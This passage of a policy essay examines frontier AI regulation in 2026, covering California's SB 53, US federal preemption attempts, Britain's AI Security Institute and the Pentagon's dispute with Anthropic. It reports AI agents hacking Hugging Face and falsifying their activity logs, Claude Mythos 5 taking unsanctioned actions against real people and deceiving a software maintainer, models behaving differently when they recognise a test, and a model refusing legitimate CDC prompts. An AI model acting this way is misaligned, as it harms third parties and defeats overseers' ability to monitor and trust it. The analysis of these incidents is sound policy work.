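The first major test of SB 53 came in July 2026, when OpenAI publicly disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the governor's Office of Emergency Services testified that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report, Mission Local reported.

Three of the four kinds of reportable incident involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. In late August, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported that agents had falsified parts of their activity logs. A lawyer could therefore argue that the fourth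 category applied, but would also have to show the materially higher catastrophic risk. Snow had testified before the researchers published their findings.

Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident, and the bill's text supports him. It would have required developers to report a model acting on its own, or a critical failure of controls, if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. It is less certain that the bill would have prevented the hack. An annual audit could easily have missed a software flaw that OpenAI did not know about. But OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, and an auditor with a legal right to ask questions could have investigated its response. The outside researchers had agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine the company's safeguards or how well it investigated and fixed the problem.

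Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The public cannot request the incident reports or internal risk summaries to check, because SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law. The state's first annual summary of incidents is not due until January 2027.

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reported that Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company on 16 November, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleging that OpenAI had misled the public about how unsafe its products were. California's older consumer law already prohibited misleading the public about a product,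 so the state could bring such a case without SB 53.

In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) call SB 53 a critical first step. They want California to get more information about serious incidents and build more capacity for independent evaluation. Some of the thirteen writers have a stake in this approach, including Cuéllar, who helped lead the original expert group and later joined Anthropic. The events of 2026 nevertheless support their recommendations. California relied on companies to describe their own risks but built little of the verification that the experts had recommended alongside this disclosure.

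### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025, before SB 53 became law, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws into a large budget bill, which the House passed by a single vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the bill and later admitted she had not known the moratorium was in it.

Supporters put the moratorium in a budget bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. Provisions in such a bill must concern money, so senators rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband funding. Members of both parties and Republican governors objected, citing child safety and states' rights. After a compromise on a five-year moratorium collapsed, the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the provision (Addicting Info, *Who gets to regulate AI?*, 2026).

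The opposition was weaker than the margin suggests. Even Ted Cruz of Texas, who had led the push for the moratorium in the Senate, voted to remove it once the compromise had failed. But the vote showed that preemption could not pass in that form, even as part of a bill that Republicans badly wanted.

Both sides based their arguments on the expectation of rapid progress. Cruz argued that state rules would hinder the United States in its race with China. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in the New York Times that AI could fundamentally change the world within two years and that a ten-year moratorium was therefore far too blunt. If Amodei was right about the pace, the moratorium would have kept states from regulating AI throughout the period when new rules were most likely to be needed. Slower progress would make the moratorium less dangerous, but it would also weaken Cruz's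 argument against state laws.

### The executive order and the attempts of 2026

Attempts to attach preemption to later must-pass bills also failed, and on 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365. A president cannot cancel a state statute by executive order, because only the Constitution, treaties, acts of Congress and regulations that Congress has authorised override state law. Trump therefore used lawsuits and federal money. He told the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). He told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws and to withhold some of the remaining federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. He also told his advisers to draft a law for Congress.

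Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required companies to manage the risk that AI discriminates in decisions such as hiring and lending. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, and the Justice Department joined the case. This was the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law. The Department argued that preventing unequal outcomes would effectively force companies to consider race, sex and religion, violating the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

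No court had ruled by 14 May, when Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement. It requires companies to tell people when AI materially influences an important decision about them, and lets people ask for a human to review an unfavourable one. The law changed within weeks of the federal government joining the lawsuit against it, but the lawsuit was not the only cause. Colorado had already delayed the original after heavy criticism from industry. Litigation over what remained was still going on in October.

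The administration's other efforts had produced no binding preemption by late November:

- On 20 March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer law, sought comments on a proposed statement that federal law already displaces state laws like Colorado's original one where they conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the Commission has no power to preempt state law.

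In Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a more substantial proposal on 4 June. Their 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years. In exchange, large developers would have had to write risk management plans before releasing new models and report critical safety incidents to CAISI, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). Trade unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats opposed it, as Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports. Congress had still not passed a preemption law by early December.

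### One rulebook, fifty or none

Supporters of preemption point out that companies sell the same model throughout the country, while states have passed hundreds of AI-related laws. A large company can pay lawyers to help it comply with them all, but a start-up may not be able to. California can also in effect set rules for people in Texas, who have no vote in its elections. In his order, Trump described the United States as racing its adversaries for supremacy in AI, and on this view unnecessary compliance costs help China.

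The complaint about cost is most convincing for laws like Colorado's, which affect many ordinary businesses that use AI. It is much less convincing for the frontier laws, because few companies train models above the threshold and New York copied most of California's requirements. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, predicted that aligning the two laws would help answer complaints about a patchwork of state laws. The alignment may not last, since New York's new office can write its own rules and Massachusetts legislators have been negotiating a bill that could require independent evaluations. Even so, publishing a safety framework is a small burden for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training. The administration's decision to license H200 chip exports to China probably mattered more to the race than anything in SB 53.

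Opponents reply that in the United States only state legislatures have passed safety duties for frontier developers, and that removing these duties without a federal standard would leave no rule at all. Laws on fraud, negligence and consumer protection would in fact still apply, but no American law would require a developer to publish a safety framework or report a dangerous incident. State laws also put pressure on Congress. Axios describes a recurring pattern in which a laboratory releases a powerful model, states advance laws in response, and Congress then starts working on a federal standard. If Congress preempted the states first, it would have much less reason to finish one.

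The reply applies fully to the 2025 moratorium but much less to the Obernolte–Trahan draft, which contained federal duties. The question for that draft was whether those duties were strong enough to justify overriding the states for three years. At METR's latest doubling time, the length of tasks that AI can complete would grow about a thousandfold in that period. Congress could amend its law before then, but its record since 2023 gives little reason to expect it to do so quickly.

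California's legislators accept part of the case for a single rulebook. SB 53 overrides any rule on frontier developers' catastrophic risks that a city or county has adopted since the start of 2025. It also lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule. In his signing statement, quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom justified the law by "the absence of a comprehensive federal framework". Anthropic supported SB 53 but preferred a federal approach. Many people on both sides would therefore accept a national standard, but they disagree about whether states must stop legislating until one exists and whether they may pass stronger laws afterwards. In November Trahan proposed a federal minimum that would leave stronger state laws in force.

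## Britain: a testing institute before a statute

Britain started with verification, which California mostly left out. Since 2023 it has built one of the strongest government teams in the world for testing frontier models, but the team has no legal right to access a model and cannot block a release. Ministers promised a law on the most powerful models in 2024, but in December 2026 the business secretary argued against one.

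### The Bletchley summit

In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published a white paper that proposed no new AI law and left the subject to existing regulators, such as those for medicines and data protection. The warnings that spring changed the government's priorities more than its view of legislation. In April it promised £100 million for a taskforce on the largest models. In May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and on 7 June, eight days after the statement on extinction, he announced that Britain would host a global summit on AI safety.

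The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". A smaller group of governments, without China, then agreed with leading companies that governments should help test new models before and after release. These agreements were not legally binding, which is partly why Sunak could arrange them in five months.

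A week before the summit, Sunak asked how a government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand. His answer was a permanent institute to study it. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* also argued that governments could regulate AI effectively only if they understood it better. This is one response to the Collingridge dilemma, because a state that tests models itself may learn what harm they can do while there is still time to act. That knowledge helps only if the state can act on it.

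### An institute that depends on permission

The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute (AISI) that November. The government promised to keep its yearly funding at the taskforce's 2024–25 level until the end of the decade, provided it still needed the money. Because the institute was part of the science and technology department, ministers could create it without an act of Parliament, and it started quickly. By early February 2024 it had hired 23 researchers and begun testing models before release, according to its progress reports. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30 frontier models, according to a Commons debate in Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety* (2025). It now has over 100 technical specialists, whereas the EU's AI Office, which has far stronger legal powers, had 38 people working on AI safety in 2026.

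Peter Kyle, the Labour technology secretary, changed the AI Safety Institute's name to the AI Security Institute in February 2025. He said in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that its staff were not "deciding what counts as bias or discrimination" and would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons. The press release from his department, DSIT, quoted Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who promised to keep working with the institute and hoped that Claude could improve British public services. The government was thus negotiating with Anthropic as a possible supplier while relying on the company's permission to test its models.

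Companies have not always given that permission. According to Computer Weekly, Politico reported in 2024 that the institute had been unable to test some models before release, despite the agreement at Bletchley. In response, the Commons science committee asked the next government to name publicly any developer that refused access, according to WiredGov. Ministers could have done that without a statute. Access then improved, and in late 2024 the institute and its American counterpart, now called CAISI, published joint tests of Anthropic and OpenAI models.

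The institute's access to unreleased models was still not secure two years later. In a written statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, disclosed that the government had spent several weeks working with the laboratories and the US government "to retain access" to models before their release. He reported success, and the institute was already testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but the effort suggests that Britain could have lost access. Narayan also wrote that Britain could not rely solely on AI companies to assess their own risks.

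### The bill that ministers promised

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. The King's Speech of 17 July 2024, in which the monarch read out the government's plans for legislation, promised only that the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" (quoted in Deniston, Edwards and Bond, *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*). The government's list of bills did not include one on AI.

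Ministers nevertheless repeated the promise in their reply to the science committee. They agreed that AI needed its own legislation and said they would shortly publish a consultation, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, from the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, cites press reports that the bill was meant to make companies' existing voluntary commitments legally binding and turn the testing institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run day to day. These aims were modest, since companies would mostly have had to keep promises they had already made.

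The reasons for delay changed. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had postponed the bill, partly to stay in line with the new Trump administration. In June it reported that they wanted a broader bill that would also cover copyright and take at least another year. When an MP asked in July whether the institute would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems "at the point of use" (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). France, Germany and Italy had made much the same argument against the EU's rules for general-purpose models. The argument makes sense for diagnostic software in a hospital, but no hospital regulator will inspect a model that a laboratory uses only internally.

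Kyle had told the Munich conference that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy* pointed out that a year into Labour's term, his government had not even published the consultation. The next King's Speech, on 13 May 2026, again contained no AI bill (IAPP, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*, 2026). Of the 37 bills it announced, the most relevant to AI would temporarily relax existing rules so that companies could test new products, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*.

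Narayan gained a seat at the cabinet table under Andy Burnham, who replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister. In October Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary", but argued that laws would fail without expertise. His example, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), was the factory inspectorate of 1833. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in mills, but they achieved little until the state appointed inspectors, at first only four. The example supports his point about enforcement, but the Factory Act of 1833 also gave the inspectors a right to enter mills and a power to make binding rules, and the institute has no such powers.

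A week after the speech, on 19 October, the government moved towards such powers by another route. It proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before the House of Lords, to help officials establish how AI-related cyber incidents happen (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). In an opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) read the new clause as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. Ministers would set much of the detail in secondary legislation, which Parliament can normally reject but not amend. Amending an existing bill saves a year or more, but if Smith is right, Parliament could grant the access power, which ministers had put off since 2024, with much less debate than a separate AI bill would receive.

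### The campaign in Parliament

The pressure for a separate bill came largely from ControlAI, a campaign group that warns of human extinction from superintelligence. In December 2024 it began sending parliamentarians unsolicited requests for meetings, at which its staff briefed them one by one and asked for their public support. By 5 May 2026 the group reported 125 signatories from several parties, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* Even if all of them sat at Westminster, they would make up less than a tenth of its MPs and peers.

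The signatories endorsed ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which holds that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security" and asks the government to deliver the binding regulation it had promised. They include Viscount Camrose, who was AI minister at the time of Bletchley, and Lord Browne, a former defence secretary. Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP, has led the campaign in the Lords, according to Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*

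Some of the campaign's later proposals went much further than the statement. In September the Labour MP Alex Sobel presented the *UK ASI Security Bill*, drafted by ControlAI, which would prohibit the development of superintelligence in Britain, restrict its precursors and commit the government to seeking an international ban. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, Sobel told MPs that such a system would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". This is securitisation in the sense of Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde, although Sobel used an ordinary bill and asked for a public vote. The bill had little chance of becoming law without government backing, as MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) noted. Signing the statement did not mean endorsing a ban, so the 125 signatures show support for regulation but not for Sobel's bill.

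The campaign shows that patient lobbying can win attention for a forecast that most politicians had never considered. It had much less effect on the government's timetable, since the King's Speech eight days after the count of 125 contained no AI bill. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, added more detailed criticism. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), its report, lists ten gaps in British law, including no right of access to models, no duty to report incidents and no power to halt a release.

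The MPs also argued that a government accountable to Parliament should decide how much risk is acceptable. Scientists can measure how much a model helps a hacker, but deciding how much help is too much is a political judgment, and without a statute each company mostly makes that judgment for itself.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 one of the institute's tests went wrong, and the institute's response shows how much a body without legal powers can do. While trying to complete a simulated hacking exercise, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and to deceive its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no evidence of resulting harm.

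The institute's security staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped the tests within about an hour. They reviewed all 122 runs of the exercise. In ten of them, agents had taken a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and an OpenAI model took the other two. The institute published these findings on 4 August.

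It also acknowledged its own mistakes. Staff had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the companies' misuse filters, both common practice in such tests, but had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked. They had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. The institute decided to make staff justify internet access each time, began introducing live monitoring, and planned an outside review by METR.

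*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026) describes how the researchers recreated the test in simulation to find out why the model acted as it did. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it targeted were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. The paper advises evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

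Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) alongside the institute's report. Without the institute, the public would have had only Anthropic's account. Anthropic and the institute disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). This matters for safety because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test may behave badly in ordinary use.

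The institute could change its own procedures, but it could not make Anthropic retrain or restrict Mythos 5. No law required the institute to publish its own failure, either. Its dependence on companies has not so far stopped it from publishing findings that embarrass them. In September, for example, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Outsiders cannot tell whether it has held back other findings to protect its relationship with a company.

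### Would a law cost Britain its access?

On 6 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that Britain might lose "access to the frontier models" if it regulated them by law. He opposed a law requiring independent tests before release and argued that no country could pass such a law alone, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*. He also saw no point in writing rules with nobody to regulate. The government hopes for international progress instead, and Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

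Part of this argument is weak, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so Britain does have a company to regulate. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, replied that Parliament can set the terms for AI sold in Britain, as the EU has done for its own market. OpenAI threatened to leave the EU in 2023 but backed down within days. But Britain is a much smaller market, so a company would lose less by delaying a launch there.

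The risk to the institute's early access is more serious. Officials fear that a new regulator could end this access, according to a Guardian report that Constantin relays. If Parliament made testing a condition of sale in Britain, a company could release its model in the United States first and submit it to British testers months later. The institute would then lose the period when its findings can most easily change a product. It might also lose the informal help that companies now give it, such as switching off their filters. The EU's AI Office, which has legal powers, has already had to resort to formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic.

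Yet this argument would justify waiting indefinitely. Sunak's government created the institute so that Britain could learn enough to legislate, and officials now cite the institute's access as a reason not to. Early access also gives the government only limited time. The institute found in July that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. That gap is much shorter than the nearly 29 months that had passed since the first King's Speech.

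Parliament could close some of the gaps without forcing companies to submit models for testing. It could require companies to report serious incidents and could protect whistleblowers, and neither measure would change the institute's arrangements. Most large developers already face similar duties in California, so they would have little reason to withdraw their models from Britain.

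## The Pentagon's 30-day deployment rule and its dispute with Anthropic

British ministers have avoided regulating AI companies partly to keep access to their models. The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has been tougher on one of these companies, Anthropic. In January 2026 the department told its staff to put new commercial models into use within 30 days, and to buy them with no restrictions on use beyond those in law. In March it declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow two uses of its Claude models. Courts in California and Washington have disagreed about whether that declaration was legal, and Congress has mostly not decided what the military may do with AI.

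### Thirty days to deploy a model

The Department of War's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) is a memorandum that Pete Hegseth, the department's head, signed on 9 January. It describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins", though it does not mention AGI. Hegseth argued that commercial models improve so fast that the armed forces cannot work with ones that are "months or years old". He told the department's chief AI office to arrange with suppliers to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release, and made this a main criterion for choosing what to buy.

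The old pace of deployment was a problem. Microsoft took 18 months to make GPT-4 available in its top-secret government cloud, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026).

The memorandum lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" to eliminate, though it does not abolish testing. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment here means that a model does not reliably do what people intend.

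Thirty days is enough for security checks and a standard set of trial tasks, but not for much investigation if something looks wrong. METR needs at least a week or two just to measure a time horizon. Britain's AI Security Institute took more than two months to publish its study of why Mythos 5 had attacked real people. Suppliers could give testers more time by handing over models before public release, but the memorandum does not require this.

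Hegseth also ordered that every AI contract include "any lawful use" language within 180 days, by 8 July. According to Defense One (2026), this meant that AI had to meet only the legal standard for military force in general, not a higher one specific to AI.

### What Anthropic refused

The military had used Claude since 2024, and for most of that time Anthropic's conditions caused no trouble. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records that the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon added an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual, as Anthropic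 had no technical means to enforce them and could not see how the military used the model.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for the weapons uses, given the harm a mistake could do. He also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". This is the pacing problem again, since a promise to obey the law offers little protection where the law is out of date. For example, federal agencies have bought Americans' location data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and AI makes it much cheaper to turn such records into profiles of millions of people.

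The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to the radio station WFMD. Going by these statements, the two sides disagreed less about the uses than about who could forbid them. The Pentagon also had a practical objection, since no commander would want to wait for a supplier's permission during an operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception.

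On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the Pentagon's terms, though his own memorandum had allowed until July to change contracts. He threatened to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk if Amodei refused, or to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The threats conflicted, because the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second that the Pentagon needed it.

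Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Trump and Hegseth gave the military six months to phase out Claude. The war with Iran began on 28 February.

### The California ruling

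Hegseth formalized the designation on 3 March under two statutes. Anthropic had to bring its challenges in different courts because the 2018 law sends cases directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

| | Defence procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
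| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | Sabotage, extract data from or otherwise manipulate products that the government buys |
| Court | Federal district court, Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Designation lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. She read the procurement law as aimed at covert acts by hostile parties, whereas Anthropic had openly refused a contract term. The government argued that it could no longer trust a company that had questioned military uses of Claude and criticised the Pentagon in the press. Lin replied that asking questions or bargaining stubbornly does not make a supplier a potential adversary.

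The Pentagon had also misunderstood the technology. Michael wrote the only risk analysis, a four-page document dated the first working day after Hegseth's announcement. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it cannot access a model once the military has deployed it, and that the Pentagon and cloud companies test each new version before deployment. The government then dropped the claim and argued instead that a future version might arrive "poisoned". Lin held that the Constitution entitled Anthropic to notice and a chance to reply before the designation, partly because the company could easily have corrected the mistake.

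Lin also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. In his memo, Michael cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for the higher risk. The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. But the Pentagon had accepted the same two restrictions for two years without calling them a risk, and the day after the designation Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity. Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

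Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. The objection has some merit, because a model may refuse a task because of how its developer trained it. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic then worked to fix the problem. Tests before deployment should catch most such refusals but are less likely to catch deliberate tampering. If the Pentagon really feared poisoned updates, it had good reason to test each new model for longer than its 30-day rule encourages.

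### The appeals ruling

The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start, refusing in April to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with how the military obtains AI in wartime. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", while Judge Karen Henderson called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach".

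On 25 September Rao and Judge Gregory Katsas ruled for the government, and Henderson dissented. The majority held that the Pentagon "had ample support" for finding that further use of Claude posed a risk covered by the Act, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Katsas wrote that balancing the risks of new technology was Hegseth's responsibility. The majority also rejected the free-speech claim. It held that the designation resulted from Anthropic's refusal of contract terms, not from what the company had said, according to Reason magazine's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

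The different wording of the statutes explains part of the conflict, since "any person" need not be an enemy. But the courts also disagreed about why Hegseth acted, and Lin had the better evidence on that question. The government had conceded in her court that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. If opacity is enough, every frontier developer is a supply-chain risk, and a defence secretary can single out any that refuses his terms. CCIA, a technology trade association, warned of this uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

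One point in the majority's favour is that a military at war has to be able to drop a supplier it distrusts, including one whose product reaches it through a subcontractor. But the Pentagon could have used ordinary procurement to stop buying Claude, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the transition.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision when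 he wrote on 20 November. Hegseth had made the formal designation four days after his social media post, and the courts had still not settled whether he could make it more than eight months later.

### Where Congress was

The defence procurement law requires the secretary, before excluding a supplier, to tell several congressional committees which milder measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent six identical letters that left this out. Lin treated the omission as a breach of the law, but Congress had not asked Hegseth for more information.

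Congress has mostly required information about military AI rather than setting limits on it. The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It is an internal policy that a defence secretary can rewrite, and the defence act for 2024 only requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about changes. The act for 2025 requires yearly reports on lethal autonomous weapons and states that AI should not weaken human control over nuclear launches. The act for 2026 added the committee that will study AGI. On surveillance, the House voted in April 2024 to stop agencies buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but the Senate did not take up the bill. Congress was quicker to provide money, and Hegseth's memorandum cites its 2025 budget law as a source of funds for moving faster.

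The war made the lack of information more serious. Newsweek reported in November 2026 that a strike on a school in Minab early in the fighting killed about 120 children. The military was using Palantir's targeting system Maven, which helped it strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing US officials blamed the school strike on old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, while Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time, but Amodei said in June that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played. According to Fox News, the military has confirmed that it used "advanced AI tools" in the war and says that humans make the final decisions.

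These accounts can be reconciled, because an officer can approve every target and still lack the time to notice that the data behind one of them is years old. In that case, neither of Anthropic's restrictions would have prevented the strike, because a person made the decision. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Until it releases them, legislators cannot know whether the remedy is newer data, more time for human review, or a limit on what AI may recommend.

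### Who should set the limits?

Hegseth answered that the president and the American people should decide, not "unelected tech executives". He is right about decisions during an operation, because someone has to be in charge and voters can remove a president. His argument is weaker for general limits, since voters cannot judge uses that the government keeps secret. The executive's internal checks also failed in this case. Michael assessed the risk posed by a company he was negotiating with, although Pentagon regulations give that job to the department's intelligence chief.

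A supplier knows its model's weaknesses and can impose a limit without waiting for a law. But nobody elected Anthropic, it could not check whether the military complied, and its terms covered only its own models. Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon as Anthropic's collapsed. Companies should still be free to refuse a sale. Anthropic's refusal brought the issue into public debate, which years of reports to Congress had not done.

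Congress is better placed than either the Pentagon or Anthropic to set lasting limits. A statute would bind every supplier and every future secretary, and the Barrier Removal Board could not waive it. Some missile defences already fire automatically because people react too slowly, so a rule requiring human approval would need exceptions. Enow suggests in *The 30-Day problem* that legislatures set broad boundaries and let expert bodies make quick technical decisions within them, subject to audit. Congress could set such boundaries in the annual defence act, without a separate bill. The Pentagon would find it hard to object to a ban on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that operate without human involvement, since its spokesman has said that it wants neither.

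## The White House in 2026: model testing, a voluntary accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In spring 2026, while the Pentagon was phasing out Claude, Anthropic built a model whose hacking ability alarmed other parts of the administration. By early December the White House had a process for reviewing frontier models before release. It had also made Anthropic withdraw two models and had agreed with six companies on dates for them to hire outside safety auditors. Congress had passed no law for any of this, and President Trump still resisted new rules for AI.

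### Claude Mythos Preview

In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public, because it considered the model too great a threat to cybersecurity. Mythos could find and exploit serious software flaws largely on its own. It found one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave a limited group of organisations access to the model so that they could repair their software before others had similar tools.

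No law required this caution, and another company might have chosen differently. OpenAI soon had a comparable model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, the two models changed the administration's view of whether government should be involved in frontier AI. Forecasts of dangerous AI had been reaching Washington since 2023 with little effect on this administration, but it changed its position within two months once a model could already break into real software.

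Federal testing at that point depended on agreements with two companies. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, their major new models before and after public release. The agreements did not cover every frontier developer, and nobody had to publish the results.

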